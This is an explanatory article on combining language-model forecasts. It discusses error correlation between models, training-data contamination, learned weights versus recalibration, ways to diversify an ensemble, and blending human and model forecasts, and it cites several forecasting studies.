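Recalibration helped more than averaging did. Alur and colleagues multiplied the log-odds of the mean forecast by about 1.73, which turns 70% into 81%. This corrected the system's tendency to stay too close to 50%, an error that all its runs shared.

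### Choosing which models to mix

Averaging forecasts from different models can cancel more of the error than averaging repeated runs of one model. Spiro's three models had error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, so averaging them should remove about 15% of their error variance, compared with less than 3% for three runs of the AIA Forecaster. Spiro puts the effective number of independent models at 1.3, but that is the limit as more such models are added, and the number for three models is about 1.2.

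The human community's Brier score of 0.084 gives a rough upper limit on how much of the models' shared error was unavoidable. Even if the unavoidable part were that large, the three models' remaining errors would have a correlation of about 0.5.

Aitchison and colleagues at the forecasting company Mantic looked for the best way to divide five forecasts among five models. Four were general-purpose models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5. The fifth was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, fine-tuned on other forecasting questions. They tested the models on 113 yes/no questions from a Metaculus tournament. The questions resolved between May and July 2025, and each model made three forecasts per question.

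They measured disagreement by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two probabilities a and b with mean m, it is

½K(a, m) + ½K(b, m)

where K(a, m) = a ln(a/m) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − m)). Forecasts of 0.4 and 0.6 have a divergence of 0.020, while forecasts of 0.79 and 0.99 have one of 0.062. The gap is 20 points in both cases, but the second pair disagree about whether the chance of "no" is 21% or 1%. Like squared distance, the divergence measures disagreement, not error correlation. By this measure, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were close to Gemini 3 Pro, while Grok 4 and the fine-tuned model were further away.

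They scored accuracy as 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability given to the actual outcome. A forecast of 50% always scores 0, and a correct forecast made with certainty scores 100.

There are 126 ways to divide a team of five forecasts among five models. Aitchison and colleagues had only three forecasts from each model, so they scored the 101 teams that use no model more than three times. They also calculated each model's replaceability, which is how far the best team's score falls when teams can't include that model. A large fall means the model is hard to replace.

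| Model | Forecasts in the best team | Points lost without the model |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 1 | about 1.7 |
| Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b | 2 | about 0.6 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | under 0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | under 0.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0 | 0 |

Grok 4 ranked only third in accuracy by itself, so its value to the team came largely from differing from the others. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were each easy to replace, presumably because either could substitute for the other, so removing both might hurt the team's accuracy much more than the table suggests. In a separate test with continuous weights, mixing GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro gained at most 0.6 points over the better of the two, while moving weight to the fine-tuned model gained about 2.7.

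These numbers are very uncertain. Aitchison and colleagues chose the best team and scored it on the same 113 questions, and they give no confidence intervals. If Grok 4 raised the team's probability from 0.05 to 0.2 for one event that then happened, the score on that question would rise by 200 points, which adds 1.8 points to the average over 113 questions. One such question could therefore account for all of Grok 4's apparent value. Aitchison and colleagues treat the ranking of the models as more reliable than the sizes of the differences, but one such question could change the ranking too.

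The comparison also left out combinations of five forecasts from a single model, because it allowed at most three per model. That omission probably matters less, since going from three runs of one model to five adds little.

### Questions with answers in the training data

A language model's training data may include the answer to a question that resolved before its training cutoff, the date when the data end. This contamination makes tests on past questions misleading and favours models with later cutoffs.

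Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, measured the effect with 15 models and 254 questions from the prediction market Manifold. Ten models were commercial and five were small enough to run on a personal computer. None could search the web. Ninety-four of the questions resolved after every model's cutoff. The table compares the Brier scores of each group's mean forecast on these clean questions and on Douven's original set of 208, most of which resolved earlier.

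| Group | Original 208 questions | 94 clean questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ten commercial models | 0.254 | 0.312 |
| Five small models | 0.345 | 0.340 |

The small models' score was 36% worse on the original questions but only 9% worse on the clean ones. The rankings of individual models on the two sets had a correlation of just 0.53. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth, while the small model Llama 3.1 8B rose from 14th to sixth. An ensemble chosen from the original results would have relied too heavily on models that had seen some of the answers.

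Web search can cause the same problem if it returns articles written after the forecast date. Alur and colleagues checked for this in the AIA Forecaster, and removing the suspect questions changed its Brier score by less than 0.001. Aitchison and colleagues used only models with cutoffs before the tournament began.

### Learned weights or recalibration?

Douven also trained two methods of combining the 15 forecasts on 160 earlier questions and tested them on the 94 clean ones. One was a logistic regression, which weights each forecast and converts the total into a probability. The other was a small neural network. The last column of the table shows how often a method gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't, over all such pairs. Random guessing would score 0.5.

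| Method | Brier score | Correctly ordered pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.241 | 0.633 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0.5 |
| Neural network | 0.264 | 0.657 |
| Simple mean | 0.313 | 0.498 |

The median did even worse, with a Brier score of 0.343. Logistic regression improved on the simple mean by 0.072, but always forecasting 50% would have improved on it by 0.063. Most of the gain could have come from making overconfident forecasts more cautious. The last column suggests that the learned weights also extracted some real information, because making every forecast more cautious would not change their order.

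Douven argues that the weights exploited differences in the models' errors. Nine of the 15 weights were negative. The sizes of the weights had a rank correlation of 0.48 with how independent each model's errors were, but only −0.08 with how accurate each model was. That fits the theory of correlated experts, but with 15 models a correlation of 0.48 is just short of statistical significance.

Douven's other evidence is a formula that uses only the difference between the forecasts of Gemini Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5. It scored 0.243 on the clean questions. However, it can only give probabilities between 0.27 and 0.73, so it would score fairly close to 0.25 even if the difference were unrelated to the outcomes. Douven also derived it from a network whose training data included about half of the clean questions.

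Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, ran a much larger test, with models as recent as GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They sorted 70 models into 16 overlapping groups, each with over 1,000 ForecastBench questions that every member had answered. They combined 1,121 pairs in which both models were less accurate than the best one in their group. They learned the weights on half of the questions and tested them on the other half.

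| Method | Pairs that matched or beat the group's best model | Pairs that matched or beat both members |
|---|---|---|
| Learned weights | 28% | 96% |
| Simple mean | 6% | 66% |

With learned weights, at least one pair matched or beat the best model in 11 of the 16 groups. Using three models raised this to 12, and using four or five brought it back to 11.

Recalibration explains part of this result too, because the weights didn't have to add up to one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large got weights of 0.45 and 0.23, so if both forecast 0.6, the combined forecast was only 0.41. Weights that add up to less than one correct a shared bias towards "yes". In the five groups where pairs had the clearest advantage, the best pair's weights added up to between 0.66 and 0.79. In the groups with the newest models, they added up to about one, and the best pair's advantage was smaller.

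Peng and colleagues tested this explanation by recalibrating each weaker model separately. The best recalibrated model matched or beat the group's best model in seven groups, compared with 11 for the best pair. But a group of 18 models has 17 weaker ones and up to 136 pairs of them, so choosing the best from the test results favours the pairs, which offer more candidates. They also did not recalibrate the group's best model. Combining models probably helped more than recalibration alone, but by less than the gap between seven groups and 11 suggests.

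### Shared leanings and unequal skill

In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) found an extreme case of shared error in daily stock recommendations. Between February and November 2026, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek gave advice on 24 large American companies, mostly in technology. When all three gave a buy or sell recommendation on the same stock, they all said "buy" 97% of the time in calm markets and 96% after a fall. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, which makes the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent ones. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% for three independent models of the same accuracy.

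These figures leave out days when any model advised holding a stock, so they understate how often the models disagreed. The correlation is also high partly because the only choices were "buy" and "sell", and models that give the same answer are always right or wrong together. Probabilities might have shown differences between models that made the same recommendation. Still, when all three models agreed, the second and third answers added almost no evidence that the first was right.

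Large differences in accuracy can also make an ensemble worse than its best member. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a tournament in which 20 language models ranked business ventures before the outcomes were known. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone did better than both an ensemble of the top three models and one of all 20. Combining its ranking with the best human evaluator's also made it worse. The combinations used standard rules without learned weights, so a strong model had no more influence than a weak one. However, nobody could be sure beforehand which model would win, so an organiser who picked just one might have done worse than an ensemble.

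### Ways to make the forecasts differ

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, compared the effects of using different models and different evidence. They had groups of three models forecast 202 Metaculus questions. Each group contained either one each of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, or three copies of one of them. They prepared three pieces of evidence for each question. In some groups every member saw all three, and in others each member saw a different one. The table shows the log loss of the groups' median forecasts, where lower is better.

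| Group | Different evidence | Same evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Three different models | 0.475 | 0.501 |
| Three copies of one model | 0.517 | 0.525 |

Using different models instead of copies of one model lowered the loss by 0.042 when members had different evidence and by 0.024 when they shared the same evidence. Giving members different evidence lowered it by 0.026 with different models and by 0.008 with copies. Schneider and Schramm did not report significance tests for these comparisons, and scores varied so much between questions that chance could explain the differences. The figures for copies are averages over all three models, so they don't show whether a mixed group beats three copies of the best model.

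The evidence may have been too weak for a fair test, since seeing more of it did not significantly improve individual forecasts. Good evidence can improve forecasts a lot. On 64 prediction markets, the AIA Forecaster had a Brier score of 0.100 with web search and 0.361 without it. Splitting up the evidence among models therefore makes sense only if each model still gets the information it needs. Letting each one run its own search is safer than withholding an important article from two models out of three.

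Schneider and Schramm then let the members read each other's forecasts and reasons and revise their own. The loss fell by about 0.02 in the mixed groups and rose slightly among copies. Only the improvement for different models with the same evidence was statistically significant (p = 0.017), and it would not remain significant after a standard correction for running four tests. A survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), describes research in which giving each model its own evidence prevented herding and led to more substantial revisions than giving them all the same evidence.

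Fine-tuning looks promising, but the evidence comes mainly from the single fine-tuned model that Aitchison and colleagues tested. Fine-tuning also requires a set of resolved questions and a model that the organiser can train. If several organisers fine-tune the same model on the same questions, their forecasts may become more alike.

Changing the prompt is the easiest method but has the least evidence to support it. Spiro tried other prompts on some of the questions and found similar patterns of error. Like asking one person to use several strategies, changing the prompt leaves the underlying knowledge unchanged, so it will probably offset fewer errors than using a different model.

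It is better to measure how much models differ than to assume they differ because different developers made them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared ensembles selected for measured diversity with other ensembles of similar ability. The diverse ensembles gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten question-answering benchmarks. On a set of difficult science questions, they were wrong on 7.3% of questions, compared with 9.3% for the other ensembles. The benchmark questions had known answers, so the benefit for forecasting could differ.

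### Adding people, and keeping them independent

Adding human forecasts to a model's can improve accuracy more than adding another model's. On the 1,610 prediction-market questions, the AIA Forecaster had a Brier score of 0.126 and the market price scored 0.111. A weighted mean of the two, with about a third of the weight on the AIA Forecaster, scored 0.106. The ambiguity decomposition implies that the two forecasts typically differed by roughly 20 percentage points. Combining them did not help on an easier set of market questions, where the AIA Forecaster beat the market (0.075 against 0.097).

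Averaging human and model forecasts may work better than showing one group's forecasts to the other. Schoenegger and colleagues showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the human crowd's median forecast and let them revise their own. This improved the models' accuracy by 17% to 28%, but averaging the human and model forecasts worked better.

People add less to a combined forecast if they have already consulted the same models. To see whether this was happening, Spiro examined 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022. He tested whether the community's forecasts from February 2023 onwards had moved towards those of his three models, compared with its forecasts before the launch. They had, but mostly because the later community forecasts and the models' forecasts were both closer to what eventually happened. After accounting for this, a model forecast 10 points above the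 community's pre-launch forecast was associated with a rise of only 0.2 points in the community's forecast, which was not statistically significant.

The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so it can't rule one out. The three models were also newer than the version of ChatGPT that people could consult in early 2023. And Metaculus forecasters, who were far more accurate than the models, had less reason than most people to copy them.

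Spiro also found that the errors in people's forecasts from before ChatGPT existed resembled the models' errors. Across five subject areas, the average biases of people and models had a correlation of 0.87. On technology questions, both overestimated the chance of "yes" by 0.25. Models may have learned these biases from human writing, in which case people could share a model's errors without ever having used it. After ChatGPT's launch the correlation was −0.28, but with only five subject areas and 60 later questions, the change could easily be due to chance.

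Some indirect evidence comes from financial markets. Zhang cites a study of stock orders after ChatGPT's launch, which found that trading became more one-sided in companies that are hard to analyse. We would expect this if many investors relied on the same models, although other changes in the market could have had the same effect.
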